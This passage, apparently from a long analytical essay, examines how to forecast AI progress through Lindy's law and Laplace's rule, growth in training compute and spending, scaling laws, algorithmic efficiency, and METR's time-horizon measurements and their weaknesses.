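Pierre-Simon Laplace had derived a similar rule differently in the early nineteenth century. If something has happened on all n occasions so far, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen next time. This rule gives the 7/8 chance of a seventh yearly doubling after six in a row. In Laplace's own example, quoted in *The sun always rises?* (2009), the sun had risen for 1,826,213 days, or about five thousand years, so the odds were 1,826,214 to one that it would rise again.

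The chance that an unbroken run of n steps ends within the next m steps is m/(n + m + 1). If AI progress has lasted seven years, the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/10, or 20%. Counting in months instead gives 24/109, or 22%, and the answer approaches Gott's as the steps get shorter.

For a short record, the choice of time step matters much more. With no data at all, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of failure in the first step, whether a step is a day or a century. According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, the rule therefore tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) propose a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. For an unbroken run, the corrected rule again gives s/(t + s).

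The formulas agree, but their assumptions differ. Gott assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. Laplace assumes that the trend has the same chance of ending in every period and that, before any data arrive, all values of that chance are equally likely. Neither requires the causes of growth to stay the same, but Laplace's version requires the trend to be no more likely to end in its eighth year than in its first.

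Under Laplace's assumptions, a trend's chance of ending stays the same as it ages, and a long run is evidence that this chance was low all along. Ord compares the trend to a radioactive atom of unknown type. The atom's chance of decaying never changes, but the longer it survives, the more likely it is to be a stable type.

Ord also considers what happens if the danger of a trend ending grows. If the danger rises in proportion to the trend's age, an older trend still has a longer expected future, but the AI trend's chance of ending within two years is 40% instead of 22%. If the danger rises exponentially, as the danger of death does in old age, Lindy's law fails. The danger could easily rise this way for a trend that needs ever more money or researchers to continue, as Moore's law did. A forecaster who looked only at the age of Moore's law would have grown more confident with each decade and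 missed this possibility.

### Plays, world leaders and old dogs

Gott tested the formula on things in progress on the day the 1993 paper appeared. The 95% version predicts a remaining life between 1/39 and 39 times the present age. Ord reports that 42 of the 44 New York plays running that day had closed by 2016, all within the predicted limits. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports a success rate of nearly 95% for 313 world leaders.

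These limits are very wide. For the musical *Cats*, which had been running for 3,885 days, they went from 100 days to 415 years. For a seven-year-old AI trend, they go from about two months to 273 years.

Ord shows that this kind of success doesn't require age to be informative. Suppose we estimate each person's remaining years once a year throughout their life, always using their current age as the estimate. Half of these estimates will be too low and half too high. They will also be very inaccurate, because a five-year-old will be predicted to live five more years and a ninety-year-old ninety more.

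Caves proposed a harsher test, using the ages of 24 dogs supplied by colleagues. Six of the dogs were more than ten years old, and Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of those six that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor. Gott objected that the formula applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs are "special by definition". This objection is fair for dogs, but it makes the formula hard to use on famous trends. People pay attention to AI progress because it has been unusually fast for an unusually long time, which makes it more like one of the oldest dogs than a random one.

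Age predicts how much longer some kinds of things will last but not others, so the relationship has to be checked for each kind. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) found that Wikipedia text is less likely to change the longer it has survived. But *A Universal Lifetime Distribution for Multi-Species Systems* (2015) found roughly exponential lifetimes for series in three Japanese comic magazines, so a long-running series was about as likely to end soon as a new one. To test whether age predicts how much longer a technological trend will last, someone would need the lengths of many past trends, including those that ended too soon to become well known.

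In 1960, von Foerster's curve for world population was based on nearly two thousand years of data, so the formula would have given it a 0.5% chance of breaking within ten years. It broke within that decade. Under the formula, about one in 200 such trends would break that soon, so a single failure can't refute it, especially since we chose this case because it failed.

### What the observer knows

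Caves also rejects Gott's reasoning, because someone who knows that the Wall is eight years old is at a known moment in its life rather than a random one. By the rules of probability, learning the age rules out shorter lifetimes but leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. Gott's formula then follows only from a particular starting belief, in which a total life of 10 to 20 years is twice as likely as one of 20 to 40, which is twice as likely as one of 40 to 80, and so on. That belief includes no typical lifetime, so it is unreasonable when one is known. If a timer always runs for 30 minutes and has run for 20, the formula still gives it an even chance of running for 20 more.

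Even a rough idea of how long something is likely to last can change the forecast. In 1993 the journal *Nature* was 123 years old, so Gott's formula gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years. Caves gets 13% by assuming a constant death rate of one in sixty a year, which implies a time scale of 60 years, roughly a human lifetime. A compromise in which past survival still affects the forecast gives 31%.

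The philosophers Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend a weaker version of the rule. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years. It would be more surprising if the older one stopped in the next few minutes. They conclude that age is often evidence of a longer future, but admit that people usually know too much for Gott's exact formula to apply. Elliott Sober advised people without data to go and get some, but Monton and Kierland reply that a person may still need an estimate in the meantime.

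For AI, forecasters already have some of that data. They know roughly how long data centers take to build and how much they cost, and they can estimate some of the limits on computing power. Alexander agrees that the best way to predict a trend is to understand the process behind it, and he offers Lindy's law to people who distrust models of that process. The law is therefore a fallback, and forecasters should give its 22% figure less weight as they learn more about the causes.

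Gott's formula also depends on how people come across a trend. He would not apply it at a wedding, because guests are invited to see a marriage begin. With trends, few people notice one until it has run for several years, and when a field is growing, most of the people who study it also arrive late. Suppose the number of people who have ever worked on AI doubles every two years. If one of them treats their place among all past and future AI workers as random, there is an even chance that at least as many are still to come, but at this pace that would take only two more years. If they instead treat the present as a random moment in a trend that began in 2019, there is an even chance that the trend will last at least seven more years. Gott's argument doesn't determine which assumption to use.

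### Who owes a model

Alexander argues that anyone who claims AI progress will stop before it reaches some alarming level should either present a model of the causes or explain why their default isn't Lindy's law. This is a good reply to people who conclude that AI progress is about to flatten merely because every exponential eventually must.

But a sceptic can accept Lindy's law and count from September 2024, which makes the trend slightly more likely than not to end within two years. To defend 2019 as the better starting date, Alexander would have to explain what has been driving progress. People who expect the trend to continue need such an explanation too. Even counting from 2019, Lindy's law gives the trend less than an even chance of lasting ten more years, so anyone confident of a decade of steady progress must be relying on something besides the trend's age.

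## Extrapolating the growth of computing power for AI

Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019 because companies began training much larger models then. Forecasters can measure this cause directly using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Growth in training compute is an input trend, meaning growth in what goes into a technology rather than in what the technology can do.

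Forecasting AI capabilities from an input such as computing power requires two trends to continue. Computing power has to keep growing, and each doubling has to keep producing the same improvement. If computing power doubles n times a year and each doubling adds k points to a capability score, the score rises by n × k points a year. If n and k each fell by a quarter, progress would slow by about 44%.

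In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give three reasons to expect growth in computing power and returns to scale to continue: computing trends follow from the economics of hardware, investors are betting their own money, and the returns to scale have been regular so far. But one of the most widely read forecasts of this kind failed almost immediately.

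### The 2018 estimate and later ones

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. OpenAI thought that "as long as this trend continues", it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of 2018.

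Extending the "AI and Compute" trend by three years gives more than ten further doublings of computing power, but *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021.

A cost calculation would have cast doubt on the forecast in 2018. If chips deliver about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year, the cost of the largest run has to grow almost eightfold a year to keep up with the trend. Companies can increase their spending that fast only while it is small. At that rate, a $10 million run in 2018 would imply a $270 billion run in 2023.

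*Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) now estimates slower growth, with training compute for the largest language models increasing fivefold a year since 2020, or doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is four to six times a year. Ten years of growth at the top of that interval would produce almost 60 times as much compute as ten years at the bottom. The recent part of the trend is the least certain, because companies have published little about their largest models since early 2025.

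### Longer runs, better chips and more money

A company can perform more operations by training for longer, buying chips that do more per dollar, or spending more on chips to run at the same time. Epoch AI has estimated the growth from the first two, and dividing the fivefold total by those estimates gives the growth in spending on chips.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth, on a logarithmic scale |
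|---|---|---|
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| More performance per dollar | 1.49 | 25% |
| More spending on chips at a time | about 2.4 | 54% |
| Together | 5 | 100% |

The shares are rough because the estimates cover slightly different years. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs.

Longer runs will probably stop contributing first. Chips and training methods improve while a run is under way, so a company that wants the best possible model by a certain date may do better to start later with better ones. Suppose chips and methods together improve by a factor of e^g a year. A run that lasts L years and ends on the chosen date has to use the chips and methods of L years earlier, so its effective size is proportional to

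L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of hardware and algorithms. Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, so g is ln(1.35 × 3), or 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. If the largest runs keep lengthening at their past rate, they will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold unless companies added chips faster. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length would be less than six months, and longer runs would stop adding to growth sooner.

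Performance per dollar has no such clear limit in the next few years, but it improves in jumps. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### How long spending can grow

More than half of the growth in computing power has to come from increased spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The large cloud companies that pay for most of it were increasing their investment by about 70% a year.

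OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than that because they started with a small share of the world's chips, about 15–20% between them at the end of 2025. Suppose two companies with 20% between them quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that they can grow only about as fast as the industry, and continuing to quadruple would require total investment to more than double every year. If investment started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would exceed today's world output by about 2034. Moore extrapolated chip revenue in a similar way to show that its growth could not continue.

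The supply of chips is already growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Individual suppliers can still speed up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes with Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

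The supply of electric power for AI has to grow too. OpenAI's data centers could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would fit the company's internal forecast. If that happens, growth in capacity will have slowed from threefold to 2.5-fold a year.

A data center that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so forecasters can look at what is under construction as well as at past trends. The largest known data center today has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Meta plans to have one with the power of 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds a larger one by then, the computing power of the largest site will have grown only a little more than twofold a year. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would eventually have to be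 spread over several sites, which makes training less efficient.

### A forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined how power, chip manufacturing, data and delays in moving information between chips could limit the growth of AI training. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030, an increase in scale over GPT-4 as large as GPT-4's over GPT-2. Power would be the first limit, followed by chips.

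We can partly check this forecast. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak, such a run would need about 21 million H100s for nine months. That is about as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had combined. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2029, the run would need only about 3% of it. The forecast still looks reasonable as far as chips are concerned.

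But this forecast is of what companies *could* do. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would require that figure to triple every year. Companies may have better uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Continuing the hundredfold jumps between earlier GPT models would have taken 10²⁷ operations and about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while reasoning training offered similar gains with much less computing power.

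Companies can also decide to slow down. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists changes in investor sentiment and regulation among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend, alongside supply bottlenecks and the automation of research. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Such a short delay hardly affects a five-year forecast, but forecasters could not have predicted it from calculations about power or chips.

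### Scaling laws

The second regularity concerns what computing power buys. In 2020 Kaplan, then at OpenAI, and colleagues found that a language model's pretraining loss falls as a power of its size, its training data and the computing power used. Prometheus Root's *Jared Kaplan* describes these curves as spanning seven orders of magnitude. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a version known as the Chinchilla formula:

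L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. If a company divides its computing power, C, between size and data so that the loss is as low as possible, the part of the loss above 1.69 is proportional to

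C^(−0.154)

Ten times the computing power therefore removes 30% of the avoidable loss, and halving the loss takes about 90 times the computing power. This relationship has the same form as Wright's law, with computing power in place of cumulative production, so exponential growth in computing power makes the avoidable loss fall exponentially. If computing power grows fivefold each year, the avoidable loss falls by about 22% a year.

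The name "law" suggests more certainty than these fits provide. Amodei called it a misnomer in a 2024 interview quoted by Willison (2024): "They're not laws of the universe. They're empirical regularities." He was willing to bet that the regularities would continue but wasn't certain. In Popper's terms, they resemble trends because they hold under conditions that people can change.

### One law for each method

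Researchers measure a scaling law by training models of different sizes in the same way. The exponents apply to that training method, and a different method can follow a different curve. Under the 2020 law, a company with ten times the computing power should have made its model about 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should increase both by the same factor, about 3.2. Companies that switched to this approach got a lower loss from the same number of operations.

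A better method may make each operation worth a fixed number of old ones, say three, which shifts the curve but keeps its slope. Other methods change the slope. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a larger advantage over the older LSTM design at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% of the computing power at small scale but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Someone who compared methods only on small models would miss most of that gain.

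The historical record is hard to interpret because companies used more computing power and better methods at the same time between 2019 and 2025. A graph of capability against computing power therefore overstates the effect of computing power, because it includes the gains from better methods. The same problem arises with Wright's law when production grows smoothly over time.

Scaling laws also predict only pretraining loss, which can stay the same while reinforcement learning raises capability, as it did between GPT-4o and o3. A model with a lower loss can even be less capable, so an accurate forecast of loss can still rank models in the wrong order. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

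### Models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations

Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4 the year before. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the count includes reinforcement learning. A reply there notes that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

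Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one training run. But Anthropic may be unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors.

Computing power remains important despite these figures, and Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. At the speed assumed above, the largest known data center could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its yearly spending has been growing fourfold. Much of that computing power goes into experiments, synthetic training data and serving customers. So the size of the largest training run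 has become a poor quantity to extrapolate, and a company's total computing power for research may be a better one.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall seven times as fast, which also suggests that the link has shifted. If the scaling law had stayed fixed and the speed-up came only from more computing power, a company that had been doubling its training compute every year would have had to start multiplying it by about 128 a year.

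### How fast efficiency is improving

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. The best-known estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is a factor of about three a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. A later estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is a factor of about six a year.

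MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to match an earlier model's score fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year in 2023–2025. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods. It is easier to match an inefficient model with less computing power than to improve on the most efficient one. This estimate and a lower estimate of progress at the frontier can both be right, but a forecaster who wants to know how far the frontier will advance needs the lower one.

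Part of the gain in training efficiency comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is a factor of 44, or only about 1.9 per year.

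The total is probably low because the models were small, using at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Patel and Han think better methods mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, and a test on small models can't measure that. They also suspect that carefully filtering data helps small models more than large ones. If data has mattered as much for frontier models, its contribution could stall, because the existing internet can't be made much larger and filtering it has limits. Synthetic data might avoid this problem, but Patel and Han did not test it.

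Efficiency gains don't arrive independently of computing power either, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Doubling research computing power alone speeds up progress by 37%, and doubling both computing power and research labor doubles the rate of progress. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli calculates that the share is below half once we account for the chips that Anthropic had reason to add as its researchers became more productive.

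### What a slowdown would do

If methods improve only as fast as companies can run experiments, slower growth in computing power reduces progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this into a model of METR's time horizon. Let Y be the time horizon, C the computing power for training, E the computing power for experiments, and A the efficiency of the methods. Then

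Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

In the second equation, more experiments speed up progress, and A^β slows it down because ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of research computing power, which grows at rate g, this gives

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

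Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research computing power grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power doubles the time horizon's doubling time, from seven months to fourteen.

Two smooth exponential trends are weak evidence that one causes the other, so Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each family's developers used nearly the same methods for all its models, so the comparison separates the effect of computing power from that of better algorithms. The time horizon roughly followed a power law over about four orders of magnitude of computing power, almost tripling with each tenfold increase. The gains shrank somewhat at the highest levels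 of computing power. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projection, in which computing power grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability four years later than the simple trend implies, and at 80% reliability seven years later. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If returns to computing power diminish, as the Llama and Qwen data weakly suggest, even a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

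The model's main assumption is that computing power, not labor, limits the search for better methods. With human researchers added, halving the growth of computing power would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could have a much larger effect, but the model assumes that AI labor cannot speed up progress without more chips. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on computing power would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but also predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and they are now about 40 hours.

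Growth since 2025 doesn't fit the model well. In OpenAI's earlier data, research computing power and the time horizon grew at almost the same rate, a little over threefold a year. The horizon has recently doubled every 3.6 months, or grown tenfold a year, so under the model research computing power should also have grown about tenfold a year. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. Unless the share used for research rose enormously, something else sped up the time horizon, such as reinforcement learning or help from AI.

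Becker, writing as joelbkr, now doubts that the slowdown will matter much for the next milestones. Some algorithmic progress may not depend on computing power, AI labor may outweigh a shortage of chips, and remarkable capabilities may arrive before growth slows. The recent pace supports the last point. If it holds, a one-month horizon is only about two doublings, or seven months, away, while OpenAI's projected slowdown begins around 2028. Capabilities many doublings further off would still depend on what happens after 2028, and heavily on whether AI researchers can make progress without ever more chips.

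## Extrapolating AI benchmark results

Forecasters who start from computing power have to estimate how capable it will make AI systems, and the relationship between computing power and capability has been changing. They can skip this step by extrapolating an output trend instead, such as scores on AI tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and researchers usually report the percentage that a system gets right.

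Percentages are hard to extrapolate because they cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 50% in one year and to 80% in the next. A straight line gives 110% for the third year. A forecaster can avoid this by extrapolating the odds of a correct answer instead. The odds went from 1:4 to 1:1 to 4:1, so they should reach 16:1 (94%) in the third year and 64:1 (98%) in the fourth. Even if that forecast is correct, it could be almost useless, because a few badly written questions can decide a score near 100%, and a system that only just masters the test scores about the same as one that could do far harder work.

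METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* states that AI systems reach the top of new benchmarks more and more quickly, so no single benchmark can compare GPT-2 with the models of 2025. Some benchmark makers also choose questions that the best current models get wrong, so the first scores are low whether or not people find the questions hard. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks to cover a wider range of ability than any one of them can, but its points have no meaning outside the index. METR instead measures AI systems by how long people take to complete the same tasks.

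### How METR measures a time horizon

The first version of METR's test had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

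METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and timed more than 800 of their attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average on a logarithmic scale that keeps one very slow person from dominating the average. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

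For each system, METR fits a logistic curve to these results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and the fit chooses h and β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR found that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is exactly five times shorter, the odds of success fall to a quarter each time tasks become five times longer. A system with a two-hour horizon would then have these chances:

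| Length of task | 5 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against each system's release date and fits a straight line. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, and the fit gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR has more confidence in this slope than in any single horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to suit AI would raise every system's horizon together and leave the slope about the same.

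A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, about two hours. On tasks from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI systems usually finish much faster than people. The 50% success rate at the two-hour horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

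### Three versions of the estimate

In January 2026 METR replaced 15 of the tasks with 73 others, corrected 53 more, and retested 14 models. The table gives the doubling time in days for both versions. The figures for the original tasks include models released after the first paper, so they differ slightly from the 207 days it reported.

| | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
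| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The estimated pace since 2023 became a fifth faster, with a doubling about every four months, partly because METR had changed the tasks. The first GPT-4 scored 5.4 minutes on the original tasks and 3.5 minutes on the new ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 went from 289 minutes to 320. These changes alone shorten the doubling time between the two models from 172 days to 151. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the new set an improvement.

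Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the third version in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It has longer and more open-ended tasks, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The earlier figures of seven and four months cover different periods, so the three figures together aren't evidence of a steady acceleration. In January the doubling time since 2024 was already 89 days, or 2.9 months, so the November figure doesn't show that progress sped up during 2026.

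METR needed new tasks because its longest ones were no longer hard enough. By February, Cotra reports, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Although a time horizon has no maximum, once a system solves most of the longest tasks, too few failures remain to show where its success rate drops to 50%. A percentage score flattens at this point, whereas the estimated time horizon keeps rising but becomes very uncertain. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

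Long tasks are also expensive to time. METR had human times for 6 of the 14 longest tasks in the first version and only 5 of the 31 in the second. It estimated the rest, so most of the task lengths at the top of the scale, where the newest systems are, were informed guesses.

### The 2025 projection and what followed

The first paper extended its trend line and estimated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That date is still ahead, but the pace can already be checked against later models. The table takes o3's score on the January 2026 tasks and doubles it every 207 days.

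| Model | Released | Horizon at the 2025 pace | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.9 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.2 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 5.4 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | at most 14 hours | about 40 hours |

The comparison favors the projection, because o3 was already above the long-run line. Even so, by November 2026 the measured horizon was almost three times as long as it would have been at the old pace, though the last figure comes from the new tasks. The error is smaller in terms of dates. At the old pace, the horizon would have reached 40 hours in September 2027, so it reached that length at least ten months early.

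The one-month horizon is two doublings away. Even if each doubling took seven months, as in the first paper, AI systems would reach it early in 2028, before the earliest date in the original range.

Forecasters who allowed for a faster pace did somewhat better. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. Other forecasts had been too high. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably strong arguments that companies' large increases in reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached less than half of that on either set of tasks. Over those few months, extending the old trend line was more accurate than reasoning from what the companies were doing, but over the following year it gave forecasts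 that were too low.

### What the vertical axis measures

Time horizons are in hours, but METR's tests record only successes and failures. To convert these results into hours, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that this assumption fails for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty for AI barely rises with task length.

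They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, f, that converts the logarithm of human time into difficulty for AI:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

Each system has its own ability, α, while β and f are the same for all systems. The curve doesn't have to be straight, but it can never decrease. Nguyen and Fithian fitted it on four fifths of the task families, predicted the results on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every family. The curve's average score was better than the straight line's on all twelve measures of accuracy.

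In this model, a system's 50% horizon is the value of h at which f(log h) equals α/β. So where f is only a quarter as steep as usual, the same yearly gain in ability makes the logarithm of the horizon rise four times as fast. Systems from the GPT-4 period were in this flatter region, so they improved less than the chart suggests.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities, stretched to fit METR's axis, and found them almost identical to METR's published horizons. By forcing a straight line through the flat region, METR's method had in effect been plotting ability and labeling it in minutes. This supports the regularity of the trend, since the steady growth doesn't depend on converting ability to minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth, and neither their method nor METR's uses release dates to estimate a system's score. But the labels are less secure, and a forecast of a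 one-month horizon depends on them. The 228 tasks stop at about 30 hours, so they can't be used to measure how much harder a 167-hour task is than a 40-hour one. If difficulty rises little over that range, systems will cross it quickly, and if it rises steeply, they will take longer than the straight line implies.

Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR treats each task's length as exact, although it is often based on only a few people's times and excludes failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

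On a logarithmic scale, if every human time is too short by the same factor, the whole line shifts but its slope stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would change the date when a given horizon is reached by about four months at the recent pace and eight at the old one.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Suppose one-minute tasks are recorded correctly, but tasks that should take 16 hours are recorded as taking 8. The true range then contains 9.9 doublings, while the recorded one contains 8.9. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be about 3.2 months, so this bias would make METR underestimate the rate of progress.

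### Real work and judgment

A more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble the work people want AI to do. METR needs tasks that have clear instructions and that a program can score. Companies need the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, because they must score millions of attempts. AI systems therefore get the most practice on work that is easiest to test.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's scale with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizon implied by METR's scale was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The scenario *AI 2027* was off by factors of more than 100. For the best models of September 2026, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes.

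Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from scores on Epoch AI's index, not from a METR measurement, and it looks too high. If the 50% horizon is about 40 hours and the 80% horizon is still about five times shorter, the 80% horizon is roughly 8 hours on METR's scale. This reduces the gap from 133-fold to about 40-fold, which is still very large.

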